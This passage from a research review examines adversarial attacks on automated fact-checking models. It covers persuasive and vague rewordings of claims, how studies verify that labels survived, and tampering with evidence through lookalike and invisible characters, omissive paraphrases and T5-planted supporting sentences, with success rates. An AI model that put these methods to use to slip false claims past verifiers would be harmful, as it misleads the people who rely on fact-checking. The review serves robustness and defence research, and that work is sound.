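The results do not depend much on which model writes the variants or on how the verifier was trained. When Llama 3 8B wrote the variants for FEVEROUS, RoBERTa's accuracy under random persuasion was .727, nearly the same as with Qwen's. A version of Llama with no training on either dataset fell from .893 to .771 on FEVER under random persuasion, and to .153 in the worst case. But all the language models tested are small and date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current systems would do. Leite and colleagues point out that a more capable attacker might make the weaker techniques work better.

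### Evidence stops most evasion but not sabotage

RoBERTa's attack success rates differ greatly between false and true claims. The "claim only" columns are for the version trained without evidence, and show what the evidence contributes:

| | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, gold evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, random | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
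| Evasion, worst case | 99.6% | 75.9% | 99.7% | 43.4% |
| Sabotage, random | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
| Sabotage, worst case | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

When the verifier had evidence, it accepted far fewer false claims but rejected more true ones. Leite and colleagues suggest that persuasive wording makes a claim match the evidence less closely, which pushes the verifier towards "false". To give an invented example, the true claim "Nottingham Forest is based in Nottingham" might become "True football fans know that Nottingham Forest is based in Nottingham." The evidence confirms where the club is based, but not what true fans know. A verifier that has learned to accept only what the evidence supports may reject the whole sentence.

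The two-label design probably makes this worse. A system with a third label could mark a claim NOT ENOUGH INFO when part of it has no match in the evidence. For a true claim, that would still be a mistake, but a less harmful one than calling it false. The experiment cannot measure how many of the sabotaged claims would have received that label.

When a verifier has good evidence, adding persuasion at random is therefore effective at getting true claims rejected but not at getting false ones accepted. Campaigners could unintentionally cause the same errors by wording true claims persuasively.

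Evasion is far easier when the attacker can query the model. With 15 variants per false claim, a random evasion rate of 7.0% gives an average of about one successful variant per claim (15 × 0.07 = 1.05), and most false claims had at least one.

The exact share of false claims that evade the verifier is uncertain because the published figures do not quite agree. In the worst case, the verifier's accuracy on FEVER was .164. Half the claims were false, and the verifier judged almost none of the true ones correctly, so it must have judged about 33% of the false ones correctly. Roughly 65% of false claims therefore evaded it, somewhat below the reported 75.9%.

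### Why vague wording does the most harm

An attacker who chooses the right technique can also do much better than chance without any queries. The next table gives the evasion rate for some of the techniques when RoBERTa had gold evidence. The last two columns show how much each technique disrupted the search for evidence on FEVER.

Leite and colleagues tested two retrievers. BM25 ranks pages by the words they share with the claim, giving more weight to rare words. Contriever converts the claim and each page into lists of numbers and compares those, so it can match different words with similar meanings. They measured recall at five, the share of the gold evidence that appears in the top five results.

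| Technique | Evasion, FEVER | Evasion, FEVEROUS | Recall lost, BM25 (points) | Recall lost, Contriever (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 38% | 15% | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Repetition | 25% | 10% | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Appeal to values | 11% | 4% | 27.1 | 11.6 |
| Flag waving | 10% | 6% | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| Slogan | 7% | 18% | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| Appeal to popularity | 5% | 6% | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| Loaded language | 4% | 3% | 14.4 | 2.4 |
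| Red herring | 1% | 1% | 14.2 | 2.7 |
| Random choice from all 15 | 7.0% | 3.9% | 17.4 | 8.0 |

Vague wording, which the paper calls obfuscation, hurt both retrievers more than any other technique on both datasets. It also had the highest evasion rate on FEVER, where it and repetition together accounted for about half of all successful evasions.

Vague wording makes verification harder because contradictions are easiest to find between two specific statements. One false claim was that the ending of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* is unrelated to Thanksgiving. According to the evidence, the story begins and ends with a family Thanksgiving dinner. In the rewrite, the film's conclusion has "a nuanced disconnect from the holiday season". To refute this, the verifier has to infer that Thanksgiving belongs to the holiday season and that a Thanksgiving dinner is a connection to it. Leite and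 colleagues cite earlier work in which human fact-checkers also often disagreed about vague or incomplete claims.

Retrieval gets worse because vague wording removes the names and other specific terms the retriever searches for. The original plover claim named the Malaysian plover. The rewrite calls the bird only "the species" and places its eggs "in coastal areas", which leaves a keyword search almost nothing to match. Contriever lost less recall than BM25 but still lost 42 points, because matching related words does not help when the claim no longer identifies its subject.

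This example also raises doubts about what the recall figures mean. On its own, the sentence about "the species" could refer to any bird that nests on a coast, so no reader could tell whether it is true. It counts as false only because Leite and colleagues paired it with evidence about plovers. On social media, a photograph or an earlier post might supply the missing name. Without such context, failing to find the right page does not show that the retriever is weak. The paper does not report how many of the vague rewrites omitted the name of their subject.

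Random persuasion lowered recall by less. BM25 lost 17.4 points on FEVER and 15.9 on FEVEROUS, compared with 10.6 and 2.4 under typos, the strongest of the word- and character-level attacks. Contriever lost 8.0 and 12.1 points, and its loss on FEVER was no larger than under the strongest of those simpler attacks. The worst-case attacker cut recall to 9% or less for both retrievers on both datasets.

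Leite and colleagues conclude that some techniques make the whole fact-checking process fail, but they tested the search and the verdict separately. A verifier given the wrong page might accept a vague false claim, reject it or, if it has a third label, answer NOT ENOUGH INFO. The closest test of this used the verifier that saw only claims. After vague rewording, 73% of the false FEVER claims it had caught got past it, compared with 38% for the verifier with gold evidence. Losing the evidence therefore probably makes evasion easier, but a verifier trained without evidence may behave differently from one trained with evidence and then given the wrong page.

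Leite and colleagues attribute the lower evasion rate for vague wording on FEVEROUS, 15%, to the dataset's richer evidence, which averages 4.0 pieces per claim against 1.6 on FEVER. But FEVEROUS claims are also longer and often state several facts, so a vague rewrite may leave other details for the evidence to contradict.

Newer models show related but much smaller effects. In tests by Wu, Ho and colleagues, inserting a single word such as "approximately" raised the probability of "supported" for refuted claims in all 11 models. Rewording meant to make a claim more convincing significantly lowered that probability for true claims in six models. These shifts of a few hundredths seldom changed a verdict, because the models usually gave the same answer in nearly all of ten runs. The directions of the shifts fit Leite and colleagues' results, where vague wording helped false claims and other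 persuasive wording mostly hurt true ones.

### Repetition misleads only the verifier

Repetition was the second most effective technique against RoBERTa on FEVER but barely affected the search. In one example, the false claim that there are three Hunger Games films (the evidence gives four) became "The Hunger Games, The Hunger Games, The Hunger Games–are series of three films". Repeating the title adds no new search terms, so both retrievers still find the right page.

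Leite and colleagues attribute the wrong verdict to repetition of the true or irrelevant part of the claim, which they say draws attention away from the false part. Word overlap may also contribute. The title appears in the evidence, so repeating it makes more of the claim match the evidence and makes the number three a smaller share of the text. Thorne and colleagues suspected in 2019 that verifiers rely on word overlap. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

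Techniques that change the subject or attack a person did little once the verifier had evidence. A red herring usually adds something irrelevant to the false statement without changing it, so the evidence still contradicts the claim. These rewrites averaged about ten words or word fragments longer than the originals, whereas vague rewrites were about the same length. Extra length therefore does not explain why the attacks work.

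### Earlier evidence from colloquial claims

Researchers had already found that a claim's style could disrupt the search for evidence, even when nobody was trying to deceive the system. In *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) rewrote FEVER claims as casual speech. For example, "Kung Fu Panda was released in theaters in 2006" became "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006."

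They trained a language model on conversations about Wikipedia topics, had it write several hundred versions of each claim, and filtered out those that dropped names or changed the meaning. The filter required the original claim to entail the new one. This guarantees that the label stays the same only for supported claims, but people also checked every supported and refuted claim in the test set.

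The results for their stronger verifier were:

| | Ordinary claims | Colloquial claims |
|---|---|---|
| Document recall, word-matching retriever | 90.0% | 72.2% |
| Document recall, dense retriever | 84.0% | 79.6% |
| Correct labels, gold evidence included | 77.5% | 67.7% |
| Correct labels, word-matching retriever | 73.8% | 60.9% |
| Correct labels, dense retriever | 61.1% | 61.0% |

The dense retriever, like Contriever, compares numerical representations of meaning. The word-matching retriever often treated filler words as topics and returned pages such as "Yes (band)" and "You". The unchanged accuracy in the last row looks like an exception, because a second verifier's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 51.2% with the same dense retriever.

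Kim and colleagues trained the systems separately on each kind of claim, so unfamiliarity with casual speech cannot explain the drop. In Leite and colleagues' experiment, informal rewording lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER by only 4.2 points, even though RoBERTa had not been trained on informal claims. The two tests differ in many ways, including the number of labels and the amount of irrelevant evidence, so the smaller drop does not show that verifiers have become more robust. In both tests, the change of style affected the dense retriever less than the word-matching one.

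More recent work suggests that unclear references hurt retrieval more than untidy writing does. In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) cleaned up claims from conversations before searching for evidence. Expanding contractions and restoring punctuation and capital letters changed every retrieval score by less than a point. Replacing pronouns with the names they stood for raised BM25's recall over the top 180 results from 73.9% to 76.5%. This gain fits Leite and colleagues' finding that vague wording, which often removes names, damages the search most. Park and Zubiaga did not remove filler words, so they did not measure how much harm those do.

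## Checking that the label really held

Attack papers report results for hundreds or thousands of rewritten claims, more than most research teams could check by hand. The teams rely mainly on automatic checks, most of which compare the rewrite with the original claim rather than with the evidence, on the assumption that a claim with much the same meaning will have the same label. That assumption doesn't suit persuasive rewrites, which often change the meaning but keep the label, or small edits that change the label while leaving the meaning much the same.

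### Similarity scores

A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into one embedding. Software compares the original claim with its rewrite by computing the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. It accepts the rewrite if the cosine exceeds a threshold. This catches rewrites that change the subject, but it is much less sensitive to the details that often determine a label. For example, correcting the year in the *Reign Over Me* claim makes it true but probably changes its embedding very little.

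The similarity threshold also matters a great deal. Morris and colleagues asked people whether two synonym-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, had preserved the meaning of the original texts. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". In one film review, TextFooler had changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers had to require a similarity of 0.98 between sentences and 0.9 between swapped words before judges agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived. TextFooler had required 0.5 between words.

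With those thresholds and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MNLI. Removing only the word threshold brought the rates back up to 69.8% and 82.7%, which suggests that much of the attack's apparent strength came from a lenient word threshold. But a threshold of 0.98 would probably be too strict for attacks that rephrase whole sentences, because even a good paraphrase changes most of the words.

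BERTScore pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using embeddings that depend on context, and combines the similarities into one score. A missing name or number lowers the score, but so does any large change of style. The slogan about Steven Horsford handing over the baton scored only 0.45, although it kept its label. Leite and colleagues decided against using BERTScore as a filter because it often scores valid rewrites this low. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that the score could also be too high when an adjective is replaced with its antonym. Antonyms appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings tend to be similar.

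### Entailment in one direction or both

An NLI model can test whether one claim follows from the other. For a supported claim, the test has to check that the rewrite follows from the original, and for a refuted claim, that the original follows from the rewrite.

One of the successful CAMOUFLAGE rewrites that Bethany and colleagues published shows why the direction of the test matters. The original claim, rated false, was that a law backed by Virginia Democrats had barred local sheriffs from having military equipment. The rewrite referred to "a proposal", "reportedly supported" by those Democrats, that sheriffs should face restrictions. A law that bars something roughly implies that someone proposed restricting it, so a test of whether the original implies the rewrite might accept the change. A test of whether the rewrite implies the original should reject it, because a proposal need not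 become law, and so the rewrite could be true even though the original is false.

Strengthening or weakening a claim labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO can change its label. The evidence may refute the stronger version, as with Zheng and Zhu's neutral pairs, or support the weaker one.

Requiring the original and rewritten claims to entail each other, which amounts to requiring semantic equivalence, is safe for every label but rules out many fair rewrites. A strict reader might even object to the rephrasing in FEVER's own guidelines, because visiting "some places" in the United Kingdom is not quite the same as touring it.

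Ou and colleagues deal with this by loosening the test at the end of their attack, so that a rewrite only has to avoid contradicting the original. That condition alone does little to guarantee that the label stays the same. For example, dropping the false date from the *Reign Over Me* claim contradicts nothing in the original but makes the claim true.

### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can follow instructions about what to ignore. CAMOUFLAGE's check compares the core assertion and disregards wording and style, so it should catch an added fact even when the similarity scores stay high. Under Bethany and colleagues' guidelines for human annotators, for example, a claim that coffee makes people alert is no longer equivalent to the original if the new version adds a remark about preventing cancer.

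It is harder to judge whether the label still holds when a rewrite hedges the claim. In one of CAMOUFLAGE's published examples, the original claim was that "they" had passed the flu off as COVID-19 and would do the same with monkeypox and shingles. In the rewrite, there was "a narrative suggesting" the first part, and "some voices" were worried about the second. The rewrite passed every check, and the fact-checking system changed its verdict from false to true. But the original claim is itself an instance of such a narrative, so the rewrite, read literally, is true and the system's new verdict was correct.

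The paper gives six examples of false claims that passed as true after the attack. Only one rewritten claim, about Harvard's untaxed endowment, asserts about as much as the original. The other five weaken the claim with words such as "reportedly", "ostensibly" or "gave the impression". Bethany and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they do not give an error rate for the whole attack, but they do cast doubt on its evasion results.

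A small audit in *UNMASK* (2026), a study of the shortcuts that text classifiers learn, suggests how often such judges are wrong under less adversarial pressure. A human reviewer checked 50 edited NLI examples that a language model had accepted and found that 45 had kept their label. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The errors were mostly subtle shifts from entailment or contradiction to neutral, similar to the effect of a hedge.

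### People reading the evidence

The most direct check is to give people the rewritten claim and the evidence and ask them for a label. This tests label cohesion rather than similarity of meaning, so a rewrite can pass even if it means something different from the original. The result still depends on what the annotators see and how researchers word the question. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

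Human annotation also can't correct a wrong label in the dataset. In one of Leite and colleagues' published examples of evasion, the original claim is that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. The dataset labels this false, but the gold evidence printed next to it supports the claim, describing the album as her "fourth studio album and third major-label record". The rewrite makes the same assertion and adds that true fans of American music must recognise it. The verifier therefore got the original wrong and the rewrite right, but the experiment recorded a correct verdict followed by a successful attack. An annotator comparing the two claims would find no problem, and one reading the evidence might blame the rewrite for an error in the original label.

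### Certifying attacks on inference models with an inference model

Ou and colleagues test entailment with a DeBERTa model trained on the MNLI inference pairs, so they are using one inference model to check claims designed to mislead others. CAMOUFLAGE has a similar problem. Its BERTScore also uses an MNLI-trained DeBERTa, though only for word embeddings. Its judge appears to have run on GPT-4o-mini, the same model that Verifact, one of the four targets, used to reach its verdicts.

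Shared weaknesses can distort the results in either direction. If the judge overlooks a hedge that has changed the correct label, the rewrite passes, and a verifier that handles the hedge properly is marked wrong for a correct verdict. If a fair rewrite has a tangled structure that confuses both models, the judge rejects it, and a real weakness in the verifier goes unrecorded. Repeated revision makes the first problem worse.

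The judge's task is easier in one respect, because it compares a claim with a rewrite of that claim, whereas the verifier has to relate the claim to evidence written for another purpose. But the label still has to hold given the evidence, and a model that could check this reliably for any rewrite would be the robust fact-checker that these attacks show is missing.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *S1-Evo* (2026), which attacks decision-making models by adding misleading text to their input, had GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash examine 400 successful attacks. On average, the judges found that the correct answer had stayed the same in 96.75% of them. Their agreement is reassuring, but language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

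### How three attacks checked their claims

The three main language-model attacks on fact-checking each involved people at a different point:

| | Bethany and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Leite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Two similarity scores and two language-model checks | Similarity and entailment | None |
| What people judged | 200 pairs, to set thresholds | Rewrites that passed only the looser tests | 690 rewrites, to choose techniques |
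| Compared with | The original claim | The original claim | The gold evidence |

For CAMOUFLAGE, three graduate students judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, chosen to cover a wide range of scores. They agreed perfectly on whether a rewrite was coherent (Fleiss's kappa of 1.0), but less on whether it kept the meaning (0.61). Bethany and colleagues then set the thresholds at 0.61 for embedding similarity and 0.77 for BERTScore. Together with the language-model checks, these thresholds excluded every pair the annotators had rejected.

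That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers chose the thresholds to fit these 200 pairs and did not test them on new ones. They also don't say how many pairs passed. If 40 did, for example, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of about 7%. And the pairs were drafts from all stages of the attack, whereas the success rate counts only claims that also changed a verdict.

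While the DECEIVE-AFC attack was running, Ou and colleagues required an embedding similarity of at least 0.85 and entailment in both directions between the original claim and its rewrite. For the final count, they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and required only that the two claims not contradict each other. Human reviewers then checked whether the rewrites that met only the looser standard kept the "factual intent". The paper does not report how many rewrites the reviewers checked, how many they rejected or how often they agreed.

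It does include a useful experiment on the semantic guard, the component that applies the strict tests during the attack. Ou and colleagues switched it off but kept the final check:

| | Verdicts changed | Valid successes | Share of changed verdicts that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| With semantic guard | 42.1% | 36.6% | 87% |
| Without semantic guard | 43.3% | 23.1% | 53% |

The last column is the second divided by the first. Without the guard, the attack changes slightly more verdicts, but it is much weaker once the invalid rewrites are removed. The guard helps by steering the search towards changes that will pass the final check. Because that check is lenient, the share of truly valid rewrites may be lower than shown in both rows.

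Before the attack, Leite and colleagues sampled 30 rewrites for each of 23 persuasion techniques, and a trained annotator used the gold evidence to label each rewrite TRUE, FALSE or NOT ENOUGH INFO. The annotator did not see the original claim, because it might have influenced the verdict. The researchers dropped eight techniques, each of which had kept the label in 80% of cases or fewer.

Of the 450 rewrites that used the remaining 15 techniques, 406 kept their label (90.2%), 37 became unverifiable (8.2%) and seven flipped between true and false (1.6%, although the paper's text gives "less than 1.5%"). This is the only one of the three studies that tested the label against the evidence. Its main weaknesses are that it doesn't report agreement between annotators and that it checked only 30 rewrites per technique, a small sample given that one technique was kept with 25 labels preserved and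 another was dropped with 24.

### When a claim becomes unverifiable

Of the 690 rewrites, 170 became unverifiable, while only 15 had their label flipped. Of the 30 rewrites that appealed to fear, 28 became unverifiable, presumably because a warning about what might happen contains little that evidence can confirm or refute.

The correct label for such a rewrite is NOT ENOUGH INFO, but the verifiers in Leite and colleagues' experiment could answer only "true" or "false". The test scored their answers against the original label:

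| Original label | Verifier's answer to an unverifiable rewrite | What the test records |
|---|---|---|
| False | "False" | Correct verdict |
| False | "True" | Successful evasion |
| True | "True" | Correct verdict |
| True | "False" | Successful sabotage |

A verifier that rejects any claim the evidence doesn't support will output "false" in both cases. Unverifiable rewrites therefore tend to inflate the sabotage rate but go unnoticed among false claims.

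Going by the validation figures, if all the unverifiable and flipped rewrites counted as successes, they would account for roughly 10 of the 39.2 points of random sabotage on FEVER, so most of that result would stand. Random evasion was only 7.0%, less than the share of invalid rewrites. But over a third of it came from vague wording, which got 38% of false claims accepted, and only two of the 30 vague rewrites in the sample were unverifiable.

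That last count may be too low because the annotator could see the gold evidence, which can fill in what a claim leaves out, such as the name of the bird in the vague claim about the plover's eggs. Similarly, the Horsford slogan doesn't specify which baton he handed over.

CAMOUFLAGE's results for ClaimBuster have the opposite problem, because they count "not enough info" as an error. If a rewrite hedged a claim so much that nobody could check it, that answer was correct but still counted as a mistake.

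*INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, reports the two kinds of failure separately. Three annotators decided whether each altered item still had a definite answer, and then whether that answer had stayed the same. For misleading captions, the hardest case, 94.0% of items were still answerable and 94.5% of those kept their answer, so about 89% passed both tests. Fact-checking experiments could likewise report separate figures for rewrites that kept their label, flipped it or became unverifiable.

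### How label errors inflate the success rate

Let v be the share of rewrites whose label has changed, a the rate at which valid rewrites change the verdict, and b the rate at which invalid ones do. Then

measured success rate = (1 − v) × a + v × b

An accurate verifier should change its verdict when the correct label changes, so b is usually high. For example, if v = 10%, a = 20% and b = 90%, the measured rate is 18% + 9% = 27%. The rewrites whose label changed are a tenth of the total but produce a third of the apparent successes. Multiplying the measured rate by the share of valid rewrites, as Thorne and colleagues did to calculate potency, gives 24.3%, still well above the true 18%. For claims generated around trigger words, v was much higher than 10%, since the intended and annotated labels matched with an F1 of only 58.9.

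The problem grows when the attacker can choose among several variants. Take a hypothetical case in which each claim has 15 variants, 5% of variants are invalid, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 15 are valid is 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%, so about 54% of claims would have at least one invalid variant.

The selection rule favours invalid variants, though the attacker won't always pick one. If one variant of a false claim has accidentally become true, a good verifier will rate it as probably true, so Leite and colleagues' worst-case attacker is likely to choose it. The better the verifier, the more likely this is.

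Leite and colleagues' own sample allows a closer estimate. In it, 9.8% of variants were invalid, counting both flipped labels and unverifiable claims. If errors were independent, 79% of claims would have at least one invalid variant. But the errors probably cluster, because some claims are easier to distort than others. If they clustered as much as possible, the figure would be about 17%, the error rate of the least reliable technique.

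Flips alone cannot explain the worst-case evasion rate, which was roughly 65 to 76% on FEVER. With 15 variants per claim and a flip rate of 1.56% per variant, at most 15 × 1.56% = 23% of claims can have a flipped variant, provided that false claims are no more prone to flipping than true ones. Unverifiable variants could account for considerably more. Measuring their share would require annotators to examine the variants that the worst-case attacker chose, but the 690 rewrites they checked were a random sample.

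The same problem arises in research on chatbot attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines the language models that judge whether an attack has made a chatbot produce harmful content. Some attacks generate many outputs and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. For these attacks, a single positive judgement was weak evidence that the chatbot had produced harmful content.

### Audits of adversarial text

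Independent checks of older attacks have generally found many invalid examples. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four widely used ways of choosing replacement words and found that a large fraction of the replacements were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Methods based on WordNet, for instance, did not distinguish between a word's senses, and neither did the 2019 back-translation attack.

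In the largest audit, *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including three forms of inference. For most of the automatic attacks, they first discarded examples that failed to fool all three of their test models, and word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the dataset only if at least four agreed and their label matched the original. On MNLI, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65.51% to 3.77%.

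Some 60 to 80% of examples dropped out because they fooled too few models or changed too many words, and neither means that the label was wrong. This doesn't support the paper's abstract, which attributes the losses to changed meanings and confused annotators and says these affect around 90% of examples. Of the examples that reached the crowdworkers, 30 to 40% failed for lack of agreement and 20 to 30% because the label had changed, so 50 to 70% were unfit for use. Requiring four votes out of five may also remove some fair but difficult examples, so 3.77% probably understates what the attacks can do.

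In this audit, the crowdworkers' agreement on MNLI before any filtering was 0.53 for typos and between 0.24 and 0.39 for the other automatic attacks. Typos also had the highest success rate after filtering, 8.94%.

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a contest for attacks on misinformation classifiers. The entry's examples scored between 0.68 and 0.86 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but human judges found that only 11% had kept their meaning. BLEURT splits long texts into sentences and averages the scores, so one altered sentence barely affects the overall score, even though that sentence may be the claim being fact-checked.

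The other entry, described in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), did even worse. Judges checked examples only from the fact-checking task and found that 7% had kept their meaning, 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. The attack used a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. It could also delete words, which probably explains much of the nonsense.

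Attacks that use a capable language model to rewrite whole claims should produce far less nonsense, but no audit on this scale has covered them. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for decision-making models, shows what such an audit might look like. Two language models first discard altered texts whose correct answer seems to have changed. The selection then favours the texts that fool the most models out of six, and people review every altered text that remains. The human review comes after the selection, so it covers the texts most likely to have fooled models because their correct answer changed.

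## Attacks that change the evidence instead

An attacker who changes only the evidence doesn't have to show that the claim kept its label, because the claim is as true or false as it was before. Abdelnabi and Fritz's main example is the false claim "Weekly Idol is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk". The gold evidence refutes it by naming the show's two hosts, a comedian and a rapper. An attacker could edit this evidence to read "The show has a comedian and a rapper as hosts", which is true but no longer settles the claim. An attacker could also add a sentence naming Yoo Jae Suk as the host, so that some of the evidence now supports the claim.

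This freedom also affects what a wrong verdict means. If a verifier receives only the shortened sentence, NOT ENOUGH INFO is the correct answer for that input. The system as a whole has still failed, because the untampered evidence would have refuted the claim, but the failure comes from relying on a tampered source. A changed verdict exposes a weakness in how the verifier weighs evidence only if the verifier still had the genuine evidence.

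Abdelnabi and Fritz require only that the tampered text make sense and be grammatical. If moderators watch the page closely, the text must also keep some or all of the original content.

### Hiding evidence and planting it

Their taxonomy, published in final form in 2023, first divides the attacks by aim. Camouflaging attacks hide the evidence that would settle a claim, so the system usually answers NOT ENOUGH INFO. Planting attacks supply evidence for the wrong answer. Both have precedents on Wikipedia, where people have deleted mentions of political scandals and changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

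Attackers differ in the tools they need, as well as in whether they can replace text or only add it. Anyone who edits existing evidence needs a retriever to find the sentences worth editing. Some methods also need a stand-in verifier to test the edits, or a language model to write new text. In the main experiments, the attacker had a copy of the target's retriever but never of its verifier.

The target was KGAT, a verifier from 2020 that uses BERT and compares up to five retrieved sentences with the claim and with one another. Each attack changed or added at most five sentences per FEVER claim. KGAT's accuracy was:

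| Attack | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Tampered sentences retrieved | Changed verdicts that became NOT ENOUGH INFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | | |
| Hiding: word replacement | 50.7% | 59.7% | 30.3% | 69.3% |
| Hiding: paraphrase that omits the detail | 51.0% | 54.3% | 54.4% | 83.8% |
| Hiding: substitute sentence | 29.9% | 46.8% | 30.9% | 87.9% |
| Hiding: lookalike letters, 5 changes | 39.6% | 50.3% | 55.2% | 83.6% |
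| Hiding: lookalike letters aimed at the retriever, 5 changes | 62.3% | 60.5% | 31.5% | 88.9% |
| The same, 12 changes | 25.9% | 42.6% | 16.5% | 90.1% |
| Planting: rewritten evidence | not tested | 51.2% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Planting: rewritten evidence, best of 60 versions | not tested | 38.4% | 94.4% | 1.8% |

The last column shows what happened to the false claims. Camouflaging mostly stopped KGAT from refuting them, whereas planting got them accepted as true.

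### Paraphrases that leave out the answer

The gentlest camouflaging attack uses PEGASUS, a summarising model that other developers had already adapted to paraphrasing. It writes 20 versions of each sentence that the retriever considers relevant, without seeing the claim. The attacker's retriever then scores every version against the claim, and the attack keeps

x* = the paraphrase x that minimises R(x, c)

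where R(x, c) is the relevance of sentence x to claim c. A version that has lost the detail in question should look the least relevant.

In an example from Abdelnabi and Fritz, the false claim was that the record producer Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers. The original evidence began with his real name, Shane Lee Lindstrom. The paraphrase chosen to replace it was "Murda Beatz is a hip hop record producer from Fort Erie, Ontario," which is true but no longer refutes the claim because it omits his real name.

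The method fails when all 20 versions keep the detail. In one case, the paraphrase of the evidence that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food* dropped two of the three producers but kept the studio's name. In a stronger variant, GPT-2 writes a substitute sentence from the old one, and the attack again keeps the least relevant version. This lowered accuracy on supported claims to 29.9%, but it also invented content. For example, it turned a sentence about the musician Damon Albarn's school and band into a story about his discovery at the age of seven.

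### Characters that only the software notices

One attack puts lookalike letters in the evidence, whereas Mamta and Cocarascu placed them at random in claims. It can also insert invisible characters, or control codes that reorder or delete characters when the text is displayed. The sentence looks unchanged to a reader, but the model receives unfamiliar fragments. A search algorithm tries combinations of up to five changes per sentence and keeps those that most reduce a stand-in verifier's confidence in the correct label. The changes tend to fall on names and main verbs.

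Lookalike letters cut KGAT's accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 39.6%. Reordering codes cut it to 37.8%, and deletion codes to 38.9%. These are clear errors by the model, since anyone can still read the facts in the evidence.

A simpler version needs no stand-in verifier and only tries to make the retriever rate the sentence as irrelevant. With five changes per sentence it was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 62.3% on supported claims and 60.5% on refuted ones. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that the retriever gives weight to words such as "is" simply because they appear in both the claim and the sentence, so some changes are wasted on them. With 12 changes, accuracy fell to 25.9% and 42.6%.

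The attack depends on how a model splits text into pieces, so it works less well on models that split text differently. When the researchers used the same altered evidence against a version of KGAT with RoBERTa in place of BERT, accuracy on supported claims fell only as far as 60.6%, from 91.5%. The paraphrases that omit information instead of garbling it still reduced that version's accuracy to 56.8%.

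### Evidence rewritten to agree with a false claim

To plant evidence, Abdelnabi and Fritz trained a model to edit a refuting sentence until it supports the claim. They had no examples of such edits, so they built a substitute from true claims:

1. For each true claim and its gold evidence, they blanked out the words in the evidence that mattered most to a stand-in verifier.
2. They trained T5, a language model, to restore the missing words from the claim and the rest of the sentence.
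3. For the attack, they blanked out the important words of the refuting evidence and gave T5 the false claim.

T5 has learned to fill gaps in the evidence so that it agrees with the claim, even when the claim is false. For the false claim that Telemundo is an English-language network, it changed "an American Spanish language terrestrial television network owned by Comcast" to "an English language television network owned by Comcast". Most of the original wording remains, including the true statement that Comcast owns the network.

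One rewrite of each of the two most relevant sentences lowered accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 51.2%. When T5 wrote 60 versions and the attacker kept the one that the stand-in verifier scored as most supportive of the claim, accuracy fell to 38.4%. The attacker can keep the most misleading version because there is no label to preserve.

### Why hiding requires replacement and planting does not

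The experiments also compared replacing the original sentence with leaving it in place. KGAT's accuracy was:

| Attack | Claims | Original replaced | Original still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | Supported | 39.7% | 88.3% |
| Paraphrase that omits the detail | Supported | 51.0% | 88.8% |
| Rewritten evidence | Refuted | 49.2% | 51.2% |

Camouflaging evidence achieves almost nothing if the original sentence remains, because the retriever can still find it and the verifier can still use it. An attacker therefore has to control every copy of the fact that the system might find. This is easy in FEVER, where all the evidence comes from one encyclopedia and many claims have only one or two gold sentences.

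Adding a planted sentence alongside the original evidence does nearly as much damage as replacing the original with it. The planted sentence repeats the claim's terms, so the retriever nearly always returns it, and the verifier then receives one sentence that supports the claim and one that refutes it. KGAT often labeled such claims as supported, and a single planted sentence reduced accuracy on refuted claims to 44%.

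Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that such verifiers look for any agreement with the claim and don't weigh it against contrary evidence, which their training data rarely contained. A test on 150 true claims supports this. For each claim, they wrote a counterclaim, such as "Columbia Pictures released the film Soul Food", and had GPT-2 write evidence for it. In that example, three planted sentences credited Columbia and one genuine sentence credited Fox 2000. KGAT still labelled the original claim SUPPORTS, and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86. Across the 150 claims, adding more planted sentences lowered accuracy to a limited extent.

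The verifier's robustness does not explain all of that resistance, because some planted sentences did not contradict the claim. For example, the counterclaim to "Jack Falahee is a person who acts" was that he is a singer, and he could be both. When the researchers removed the gold evidence, accuracy on the 150 claims fell from 91.3% to 42.0%. Adding the planted sentences then raised it to 52.6%, so some of the text meant to refute the claims must have helped the verifier label them correctly.

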